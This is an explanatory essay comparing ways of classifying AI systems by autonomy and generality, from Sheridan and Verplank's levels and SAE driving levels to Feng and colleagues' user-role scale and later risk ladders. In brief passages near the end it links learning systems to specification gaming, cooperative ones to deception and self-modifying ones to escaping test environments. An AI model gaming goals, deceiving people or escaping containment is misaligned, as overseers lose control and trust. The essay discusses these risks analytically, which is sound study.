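# Classifying AI systems by degree of autonomy and specialisation

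## What do autonomy and specialisation mean for an AI system?

People most often classify artificial intelligence (AI) systems by two properties, autonomy and specialisation. Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without outside direction. Specialisation is how narrow a range of tasks a system can do, and its opposite is generality. A program that can only look for tumours in X-rays is highly specialised. Its autonomy depends on whether a doctor checks each of its findings, which a hospital could change without modifying the program.

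Autonomy and specialisation each have several meanings in the literature, and classification schemes disagree partly because authors use the same word for different properties. Five systems help distinguish these meanings.

### Five example systems

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting the program until its labels match the ones people gave. The developers also set the task by choosing the possible labels, and the user only supplies pictures.

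Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe the other four in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. It takes a board position and returns a move. AlphaGo learned from expert human games and then from games against itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games, and AlphaZero's developers also trained separate versions for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In every case, the developers set the game and the goal of winning it.

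A driverless taxi, such as one operated by Waymo, uses readings from cameras, radar and other sensors to control its steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train its software on recorded driving and test it in simulated traffic. The passenger chooses the destination, but the company has already decided that the car must obey traffic law and avoid collisions.

A stand-alone chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, released in 2022, takes text and returns text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then tune it to answer requests. The first stage is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. The user sets a new task with each message, and the reply has no effect on the outside world until a person acts on it.

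A language model with tools is the same kind of model connected to software that lets it open web pages, run code or edit files. Its output includes commands, and its input includes their results. Its training begins like a chat model's, and developers commonly add practice on tasks with many steps. As with a chat model, the user sets the task, but often only once, at the start. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could read screenshots, move a cursor and click. Both it and ChatGPT-3.5 are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer products such as Claude Code have the same basic structure.

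### Automation, agents and goals

Automation means using a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. A thermostat, for example, automates the switching of a heater. Engineers often contrast automation with autonomy. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) defines automation as a process that follows a fixed set of rules with little or no human interaction, and an autonomous system as one that achieves a given goal without human input while staying within rules that constrain it. Its example is an autonomous bricklaying system, which could build a wall in many situations and with many materials while still following the building plans and the building code. A thermostat can run for years with nobody near it, but *Autonomous Systems* (2018) does not count it as autonomous, because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals.

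"Agent" is harder to define. In the 1995 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called anything an agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that includes a thermostat. Later definitions are narrower. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term still has no standard definition and that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI emphasises completing the task, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises control of the process, requiring a language model to direct its own steps and use of tools.

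A workable middle course is to call a system an agent if it observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The driverless taxi clearly qualifies, but the image classifier does so only if returning a label counts as acting, which stretches the meaning of the word. Authors differ over the chat model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a stateless language model because it keeps no memory from one interaction to the next and pursues no goal across them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, include ChatGPT-3.5 among the systems they describe as agents or "proto-agents".

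A goal is the result that a system's actions are meant to bring about. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. A self-driving taxi's destination is an achievement goal, which the car stops pursuing on arrival. A thermostat's temperature range is a maintenance goal, which has no end point. There are also preferences, such as saving money rather than time, which rank the possible routes but don't determine when the trip is complete.

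A subgoal is an intermediate result on the way to a goal. For example, a warehouse robot with a low battery goes to the charging station so that it can finish its deliveries. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The taxi plans when it chooses a route, and again when it chooses another because a road is closed. Lassiter and Bent, drawing on earlier work, treat two other activities as parts of planning: breaking a large task into smaller ones, and later using feedback from people or the environment to reflect on where the plan was weak.

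### Three things called autonomy

In much of the recent writing on AI agents, autonomy means working without supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from how much the agent can do. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums that nobody checks. It can do almost nothing else, but it is highly autonomous in their sense. An agent that has a web browser and many other tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback is more capable and less autonomous. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agent products, use the word in much the same way. They specify that they mean only automation without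 a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

Planning one's own steps is a different property, which we can call *planning autonomy*. Molina uses autonomy in this sense, defining a system as autonomous with respect to a task T if it can, without the user's intervention, translate the request to perform T into a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₖ that fulfils the request. How much planning this takes depends on the distance between the request and the actions that carry it out, which Molina calls the abstraction gap. The gap is large for "Take me to the airport", which a self-driving car must translate into individual movements of the steering wheel and the brake. It is small for "Keep the room at 21 °C", because a thermostat only has to compare two temperatures to decide whether to switch a heater on.

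A system can act without human approval while working out little for itself, or the reverse. Financial firms' trading programs buy and sell on stock exchanges at enormous scale with no person approving each order. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) nonetheless treats them as lacking autonomy, because they rigidly execute strategies that the firms programmed in advance. A chat model is nearly the reverse case. Asked for a ten-week study timetable, it works out the whole plan itself, but the user reads the plan before it has any effect.

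Philosophers tend to reserve "autonomy" for choosing one's own goals, or *goal autonomy*. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the idea to Kant, who held that an autonomous being gives itself the principles it acts on. The paper calls this strong autonomy and distinguishes it from weak autonomy, which is the freedom to choose the means to someone else's goal. The distinction has affected technical vocabulary. When SAE, the engineering society behind the best-known standard for driving automation, revised that standard in 2018, it chose not to use "autonomous" at all. According to *Trust and Safety* (2021), SAE reasoned that the word means self-governance outside robotics, and that even a fully automated car runs on algorithms and takes commands from its users.

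None of the five example systems chooses its own final goal in ordinary use, but some produce subgoals. Molina counts the warehouse robot's trip to the charger as an "internal" goal because the robot's own software generates it, even though the trip serves deliveries that somebody else ordered. A claim that a system "sets its own goals" may therefore mean only that it plans. There is real dispute over whether a system without goal autonomy should be called autonomous at all.

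### Breadth and skill

There is less disagreement over how to define specialisation. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes narrow AI as specialised in one specific task or a few very similar ones. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, or developers can adapt it to do so. This requires much less than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. A chat model can be general-purpose without being close to AGI.

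Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people who have the relevant skill. For a chess program it might be the share of games won, and for an investment adviser the profit its recommendations bring. Molina points out that such a measure only compares systems that do the same class of task, so chess wins can't be compared with the speed of a trip to the airport. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes definitions of performance and generality from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Performance is the depth of a system's capabilities on a given task, and generality is their breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

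An AI system can be highly skilled without being general, and general without being highly skilled. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, not even play draughts. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but it was worse than a specialist at most of these tasks. Later language models are much better at many of the same tasks, so a broad system need not be mediocre. How general a system is also depends on the level of performance required, which somebody has to choose. ChatGPT-3.5 can make a passable attempt at a very wide range of tasks but can beat every living expert at almost none of them.

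### The model and the system around it

It matters whether one is classifying a model or a system. In machine learning, a model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with the components that make them usable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the ChatGPT app as a system and GPT-4, its core engine, as a model. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

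For a language model with tools, the most important of these components is the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which calls the scaffold a harness, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and begins again. Other components include the permissions, which determine which files, accounts and other systems the agent can reach, and the users, who may watch the agent closely or leave it unattended.

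A system's autonomy and specialisation can change while its model stays the same. Suppose a company uses one language model to chat with customers and also connects it to its billing records, with permission to issue refunds. The weights (the numbers fixed inside the model by training) are identical in both places, but with access to billing, the model can lose the company money as well as give a customer a wrong answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the classification of a foundation model, a large general model on which developers build other products, may vary hugely with its environment and tools. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so classifying the models alone would put nearly all of these products into three groups.

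Autonomy, in the sense of working without supervision, is mainly a property of the system. Generality seems to be more a property of the model, though the surrounding software can narrow it. For example, a bank's assistant that answers only questions about accounts uses a broad model for a narrow job. The interim report of 2024 would still class that assistant as general-purpose, because it counts any system built on a general-purpose model. Someone who classifies systems by the job they do would call it narrow.

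Not everyone distinguishes consistently between models and systems, either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects definitions from many organisations, including one from the Center for Humane Technology that starts by describing "AI systems" and ends by describing "an AI model". The distinction matters legally in Europe because the EU AI Act has separate rules for systems and for general-purpose models. Agents can fall under both sets of rules. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, since it usually has some form of interface, also count as a system.

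### What a classification is for

The most obvious use of classifying AI systems is to compare them. Lassiter and Bent observe that researchers use "agent" for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal on its own over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. These systems need different tests, and researchers can infer little about one kind from results for another. The vague term also causes problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

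Classification also helps in judging risk. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often causes harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for example by breaking into a website. Breadth makes risk harder to assess, because testers can check a Go-playing program on its one task but cannot try everything that people will ask of a language model.

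Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the oversight a system needs depends on its autonomy. A system that executes a predefined workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need safety checks before release and monitoring afterwards. Without grades of autonomy, they warn, regulators would apply the same standards to very different systems, and so burden harmless ones or miss dangerous ones. Feng and colleagues stress that the amount of supervision is also a design decision. Developers choose how often an agent consults its user, and they can choose differently for issuing a refund than for searching the web.

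## What do scales based on the human's role measure?

A *role-based scale* grades a system's autonomy by the work a person still does. The person does everything at the lowest level, hands over another part of the work at each step up, and only watches or is absent at the highest level. The best-known early scale was for undersea machines, and several newer scales for AI agents follow the same pattern.

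### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where the work seriously endangered their lives, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. But a small computer could already take over part of the work. With one experimental system at MIT, an operator could store the commands for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, run them by pressing a button, and take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling the control stick.

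People at the time tended to describe a system as either automated or not, which doesn't fit an arrangement like this one. Sheridan explains in a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter that habit. Their original table filled three pages. Later authors usually print a condensed version, which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What has moved from the person |
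|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Finding the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Discarding most of them |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Picking a favourite |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Carrying out the action |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | The need for a yes |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The chance to stop the action beforehand |
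| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The report that comes unrequested |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Any guarantee of a report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Whatever was left |

At levels 2 to 4, parts of the decision pass from the person to the computer. At level 5 the computer also carries out the action, and at level 6 the person's silence counts as consent. From level 7 upwards the computer already decides and acts, so the levels differ only in how much the person hears about it. The scale therefore uses one number for several different transfers, and a difference of one level doesn't mean the same thing at both ends.

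Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated some of what the ten levels combine. They listed four classes of function, roughly in the order a person performs them: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets four grades instead of one. A hospital's tumour classifier, for example, would score high on analysis and low on the rest, because a radiographer takes the X-ray and a doctor decides on the treatment. A thermostat would score high on all four, although its task is trivial.

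Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. Someone who supervises an automatic process all day may lose track of its state and respond badly when it fails, which researchers call being "out of the loop". Intermediate levels of automation seemed like a remedy because they kept the operator busy with part of the task.

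Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a simulated control task with thirty participants. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. If it failed, they found it harder to recover because they had been relieved of that part of the task. An intermediate level could help or hurt, depending on which part of the work the computer had taken over.

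MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris from 1995. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are no automation, a system that only gives advice, one that acts if the person agrees, one that acts unless the person vetoes, and full automation. The scale is close to Sheridan and Verplank's, but without the fine distinctions about reporting.

### The driving levels

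SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car takes over either steering or speed for a sustained period, as adaptive cruise control does. At level 2 it takes over both, but the driver must still watch the road and respond to what happens.

At level 3, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, including watching the road. The driver may attend to something else but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the driver no longer has to be ready, because the car must bring itself to a safe state if something breaks or conditions become unsuitable. Level 4 still applies only within stated limits, such as one city or dry weather. Level 5 has no such limits, so the car can drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver could.

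The step from level 4 to level 5 widens the range of conditions in which the car can drive itself, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. The person's share of the driving doesn't shrink, because a level 4 car already does all of it within its limits. Molina treats the range of conditions as a separate measure of autonomy. On his account, a car that can complete a journey without its driver's help both on a clear motorway and in dense city traffic is more autonomous than one that can do so only on the motorway. The SAE scale combines the range of conditions and the human's role in a single ranking, which works tolerably well for cars because they all do the same task.

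The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that equipment and vehicle makers have also defined levels of automation to fit their fields. Levels with the same number aren't equivalent across scales. In Sheridan and Verplank's table, a Level 3 computer narrows down the options, while in SAE's, a Level 3 car drives itself until it needs help.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

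Feng and colleagues built their scale for agents that can work on many kinds of task. They name each level after the role of the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request. They imagine giving one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools (a browser, code execution, document writing), the same research request at every level, so that only the division of work changes.

| Level | The user's role | Who plans | Control the user keeps |
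|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Can give feedback, request changes and pause the work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approves consequential actions and can set in advance what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

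In June 2025 they placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on users' behalf, at level 2. They placed Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, at level 3, and Devin, a programming agent, at level 4. Their two examples at level 5 were both research projects: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which attempts to do research from start to finish.

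To see what the roles involve, suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice when a customer reloads the payment page. A programmer there has an agent that can read and edit the code, run tests and release a new version of the site. The model is good enough to fix the bug by itself.

At level 1 the programmer reproduces the fault, decides which file to look at, and has the agent explain a function or suggest a line. Nothing changes in the code until she accepts it. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people learning the skill themselves.

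At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, and she changes it. She writes a test that triggers the bug herself and leaves the agent to find out when the fault first appeared. They work in parallel and can see each other's progress. When she notices the agent rewriting a part of the site unrelated to discounts, she takes over the file and finishes that part by hand.

At level 3 she no longer edits the agent's work directly. The agent plans the repair and does most of it, but stops to ask her whether the shop should refuse a second use of a code or quietly ignore it. She replies that a few codes for regular customers are supposed to work twice, so the agent changes its plan. She can also pause the agent and send it back to redo a step.

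At level 4 she says at the start that the agent must get approval before it touches customer records or releases anything. The agent then decides the question about second uses without her, writes the repair, tests it and asks permission to release it. She can still refuse, but she sees a finished repair and a yes-or-no question, and she may not notice that the repair blocks the codes for regular customers. Feng and colleagues list this kind of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. Another is that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential when nobody has listed them.

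At level 5 the agent finds the bug, repairs it and releases the new version. The programmer can follow the log and shut the agent down, but can't correct its course. If it has misunderstood the codes for regular customers, those customers may be the first to find out. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for it where a person's intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect anything outside it.

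### Is autonomy separate from capability?

The programmer's agent went from level 1 to level 5 with the same model and tools. This illustrates Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and where it works.

They propose to make that decision visible with an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level, to an outside body such as a government institute or a non-profit. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so if the shop gave its agent a new tool for changing the customer database, the developer would have to renew the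 certificate.

Certificates could help testers decide what to examine. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on how the agent decides when to consult the user for one at level 2 or 3. Certificates could also help developers who combine several agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

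Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives the limited help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, and the agent tries again. The help increases each round until the agent passes, and its level is the one that matches the least help it needed.

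This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model with a stronger one and changes nothing else. The old agent needed the programmer's advice to pass the test, but the new one passes alone. Its grade would rise from level 3 to level 5, although nobody has redesigned how it works with people. Design also affects the grade, since an agent that must wait for approval can't finish alone, however capable it is. The grade therefore combines how much help the agent needs with how often its developers make it stop. Developers can freely choose only how often it stops, which is also what a certificate could most plausibly guarantee.

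A certificate would also be a weaker guide to danger than the levels suggest. Feng and colleagues give the example of safety tests of whether an agent can earn money on its own. A level 5 agent might pass and a level 4 agent fail, but the two are about equally risky if the level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to do the same thing.

Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. A medical agent that waits for a chatbot's instructions before every action is at level 1, because its user operates it closely, even if no person sees the exchange. The scale therefore measures an agent's independence from its user, which may not be a person.

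### Capability as a key

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) links autonomy and capability more closely. It uses the driving levels as a model for grading progress towards AGI, and sets out six levels of autonomy alongside a classification by performance and generality.

At level 0, No AI, a person does everything, perhaps with ordinary software such as a text editor. At level 1, the AI is a Tool. The person fully controls the task and hands routine parts of it, such as checking grammar, to the AI. At level 2, the AI is a Consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only on request. At level 3, it is a Collaborator, an equal partner, such as a chess program that a player trains with. At level 4, it is an Expert that leads the interaction while the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous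 Agent.

These names are easy to confuse with Feng and colleagues' roles because both scales use "consultant" and "collaborator". Morris and colleagues use the words for the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use them for the user. A consultant does less than a collaborator in both cases, so "consultant" marks the lower of the two levels of AI autonomy on Morris and colleagues' scale and the higher on Feng and colleagues'.

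The top levels also differ. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system knows when to consult a human, while the user cannot answer a level 5 system on Feng and colleagues' scale. An AI personal assistant that worked alone for a week and then asked its user before signing a contract could be fully autonomous on the first scale but only level 4 on the second.

Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without requiring anyone to use them. For each level, they estimate what kind of AI would make it possible or likely for people to deploy and adopt that way of working successfully. For level 5, their estimate is a general system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. They point out that even if cars that can drive themselves everywhere become common, people will have reasons to use a car with no automation, such as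 teaching a learner, holding a driving test, having fun, or dealing with failed sensors.

The idea that greater capability permits more autonomy without requiring it seems right, and it agrees with Feng and colleagues. The claim that high autonomy needs high capability is less convincing. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent would already run unattended, and in 2025 they found real examples of their level 5 among systems far below the standard that Morris and colleagues set. The two papers disagree less if "unlock" means that people could sensibly trust the system with a wide range of work. How much capability that takes depends on the work, which the autonomy level doesn't specify.

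One of Morris and colleagues' examples shows how much a system's level depends on how its use is described. They illustrate level 4 with the use of AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding. Elsewhere in the paper they discuss AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and rate it above the world's top scientists at that single task. But AlphaFold only returns a structure when somebody submits a sequence. A biologist chooses the protein, decides why its shape matters, designs the experiments that follow and judges whether the prediction makes sense.

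That sounds more like level 2, where an AI does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. The biologist would be an operator, at level 1, on Feng and colleagues' scale. Parasuraman and colleagues would give the program a high grade for analysis and almost none for deciding or acting. One could defend level 4 by saying that the prediction leads the research and the scientist carries out the remaining subtasks, such as checking the structure in the laboratory. The level would then measure how much people rely on an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. That reliance depends mainly on how well the program performs and how much scientists trust it, and it can exist even if the program never chooses a next step.

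### The dispute over levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argued about levels of autonomy long before AI agents arrived. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop debating how to define these levels. The board thought that levels drew too much attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and operator work together. A designer also learns very little from a single level for the whole vehicle, because a mission contains many functions and the division of work can change from one phase to the next.

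*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) includes among its myths the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself and its task, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other, as when a robot is allowed to find its own way round an obstacle but can't, or is very competent but has to wait for orders.

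A system's nominal level may not describe what the person does. Some operators routinely override or second-guess a highly automated system. Others have jobs whose rules require them to do whatever a warning system advises. Such a warning system ranks low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it only makes suggestions, but the operator does little more than carry them out.

Critics have also questioned whether the levels predict anything. If they did, a designer could choose a level and know roughly how it would affect the operator's workload, attention and ability to cope with a breakdown. Kaber, whose experiment with Endsley had helped to establish this line of research, reviewed the evidence critically in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018). Jamieson and Skraaning responded by agreeing with much of the review, including that models based on human information processing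 might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of artificial laboratory tasks. But Kaber wanted to widen the models to include more of what influences the operator's behaviour, while Jamieson and Skraaning raised the possibility of abandoning levels.

In his textbook, Sheridan answers the complaint about design by writing that the levels in the 1978 paper were never intended as guidance for designing systems, and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This is a fair defence of the original scale, which described the options open to a designer, but not of later schemes that do offer guidance. Parasuraman and colleagues explicitly wanted to help designers choose. So do Feng and colleagues, who support their levels with imagined scenarios rather than experiments with users. A developer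 can still use Feng and colleagues' roles to specify who may stop an agent and when, but the older research gives little reason to expect that naming someone an approver will make that person careful.

### What the person's role leaves out

Role-based scales don't measure the difficulty of the work, which is their most important omission for AI agents. A level 5 agent might correct a spelling mistake on a shop's home page or move the whole shop to a new database. The user watches in both cases, so both jobs get the same grade, although the first takes one step and the second takes a long series of dependent steps. Role-based scales do record who makes the plan. For example, Feng and colleagues give planning to the user at level 1 and to the agent from level 3 upwards. But the scales don't record how much planning the work needs, or whether the agent could recover if its plan went wrong.

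Scales based on the human's role also don't measure which systems an agent can access. A level 4 agent connected to the live payment system can do more damage after one careless approval than a level 5 agent confined to a test copy of the shop. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools as a separate matter, so they don't intend a low level on their scale to mean that an agent is safe.

The grade also does not depend on who chose the goal. At all five levels, including level 5, the agent is carrying out the programmer's request to fix the bug. Its freedom to decide how the shop should treat a second discount code is only a freedom to choose the means. A scale of this kind can count that as full autonomy whether or not the agent could have wanted anything else.

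## How can a system's own planning be graded?

Several schemes grade what a system does between receiving information and acting, rather than the person's role. Some rate how advanced a system is by the information it uses to choose an action, others by how hard it is to predict or how complicated a goal it can pursue.

### Five kinds of agent

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Russell and Norvig sort agents by how their programs choose actions. Their main example is an automated taxi, which nobody could build at the time. Suppose the taxi is on a motorway and the car in front brakes.

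A *simple reflex agent* chooses an action by applying a rule to what its sensors detect now. For example, an automated taxi brakes when the car in front shows brake lights. The rule fails when one camera image isn't enough to tell whether the car is braking, as with older cars whose tail lights and brake lights look alike.

A *model-based agent* also keeps track of things it can't currently see. When driving, for example, it compares each image with the previous one to detect whether two red lights have just come on. It keeps a record of a van that has just dropped out of view in the mirror, so it doesn't swerve into the next lane. To update that record, it needs information about how the world changes on its own and how the agent's actions change the world.

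A *goal-based agent* predicts what its actions would lead to and picks one that achieves its goal. When driving, it might predict that the car in front will slow down, find that only braking will prevent a collision, and brake. The reflex agent also brakes, but with less computation. If it starts to rain, the goal-based agent can update one fact, how well its brakes work, and all its braking decisions change, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite many of the reflex agent's rules.

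A *utility-based agent* gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how desirable it is. This lets the agent weigh one aim against another and allow for uncertainty. Suppose braking has a utility of 0, overtaking safely has a utility of 1 because it saves time, and a collision has a utility of −10,000. If overtaking carries a 0.1% risk of collision, its expected utility is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000), or about −9, so the taxi brakes.

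Later editions of the textbook add a *learning agent*. One part chooses actions, and another uses feedback on how well they worked to adjust later choices. If the taxi stops closer to the car in front than it predicted, it brakes earlier next time.

The first four types are ordered from least to most flexible, and each adds something to the one before. Learning is not a further step in this order, because any of the other four types can learn. Even a reflex agent could learn its braking rule from examples. A system can also largely skip a step. A chess program can choose moves by their consequences but has little need to keep track of hidden things, because it sees the whole board. An agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal its type, either. Russell and Norvig point out that some utility functions can be translated into a set of goals, so that a goal-based agent makes the same decisions as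 a utility-based one.

### Five aspects of autonomy

In *Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis divides autonomy into five aspects instead of ranking types of agent. Perception turns raw sensor data into relevant information, such as the position and speed of a cyclist. Reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the current situation, and planning finds actions that achieve them. Self-adaptation adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change how the system manages goals and makes plans.

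To define planning, Sifakis represents the agent's surroundings as states linked by controllable changes, which the agent triggers, and uncontrollable changes, which happen anyway. A plan must reach a target state without passing through a bad one, whatever uncontrollable changes occur. For a taxi turning across oncoming traffic, the target is the side road and the bad state is a collision. "Turn now" is not a valid plan if an oncoming car could speed up and hit the taxi, but "wait for the car to pass, then turn" may be.

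If the set of states is finite, an algorithm can compute every valid plan in advance. Real traffic has far too many states for that, so a driverless car has to plan a limited distance ahead while it drives, using rules of thumb and stored patterns to save time.

The five aspects have no order. Sifakis calls them orthogonal, meaning that a system can have one without another. A driverless car needs all five, but his example of a chess-playing robot needs only goal management and planning, because the robot can read the board without ambiguity and the rules never change.

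In Sifakis's scheme, a fully autonomous machine performs all five functions, and at lower levels a person performs some of them. As with Parasuraman and colleagues' separate grades for four functions, one can't always say which of two systems is more autonomous. For example, one delivery robot might interpret its own camera images but follow a route that a person planned, while another plans its own route from a map that a person keeps up to date. Neither ranks above the other, so the scheme gives only a partial order, and only among agents with the same goals.

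### From deterministic to self-modifying

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses a single scale based on five yes-or-no questions about a system. Can a supervisor see how it gets from input to output? Does the same input always produce the same output? Can the system learn while it operates? Can it, with help from people or other systems, change how it interacts with its surroundings, for instance by gaining a new source of data? Can it modify its own structure, or copy itself without human help?

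Their six levels closely follow the five in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020). The examples below for levels 1 to 5 are based on the ones in that paper.

| Level | Name | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic | Nothing: visible steps lead from each input to a fixed output | A simple calculator |
| 2 | Non-transparent | People can't fully trace the steps | A program that weighs many factors in a way its operator can't follow |
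| 3 | Indeterministic | The same input can produce different outputs | A program with a deliberate element of chance |
| 4 | Adaptable | The system learns during operation | A program that learns from its own results |
| 5 | Cooperative | Other agents help it to change its inputs or interactions | A learning program that also draws new data from the internet |
| 6 | Autopoietic ("self-making") | The system modifies or copies itself | A program that rewrites its own code |

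In the 2020 version, a system that becomes non-transparent at level 2 stays that way at every higher level, but Gipiškis and colleagues list levels 3 to 6 as transparent. This is probably a mistake, since a program that rewrites itself should be harder to trace than one that doesn't.

The ladder is based on the assumption that systems acquire these properties in a fixed order. Gipiškis and colleagues rely on that order when they discuss risk, holding that each level has all the risks of the levels below it plus some of its own. They associate adaptable systems with specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose), cooperative systems with deception, and self-modifying systems with escape from the closed environments that developers use for testing.

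But systems can easily skip levels. Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and only six of these correspond to a level. A primitive computer worm copies itself from machine to machine by fixed steps that any programmer can read, so it has the defining property of level 6 but none of the properties that levels 2 to 5 introduce. A language model with web search can take in new data although its weights stay fixed, so it arguably reaches level 5 without passing through level 4. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that yes-or-no answers are a simplification, because each property comes in degrees, but even with finer grades a system could have a later property without the earlier ones.

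The ladder also barely measures planning. Gipiškis and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision, but none of their five questions is about sequences of actions. A route planner that compares thousands of roads by a published method would be at level 1, while a program that chose roads at random would be at level 3.

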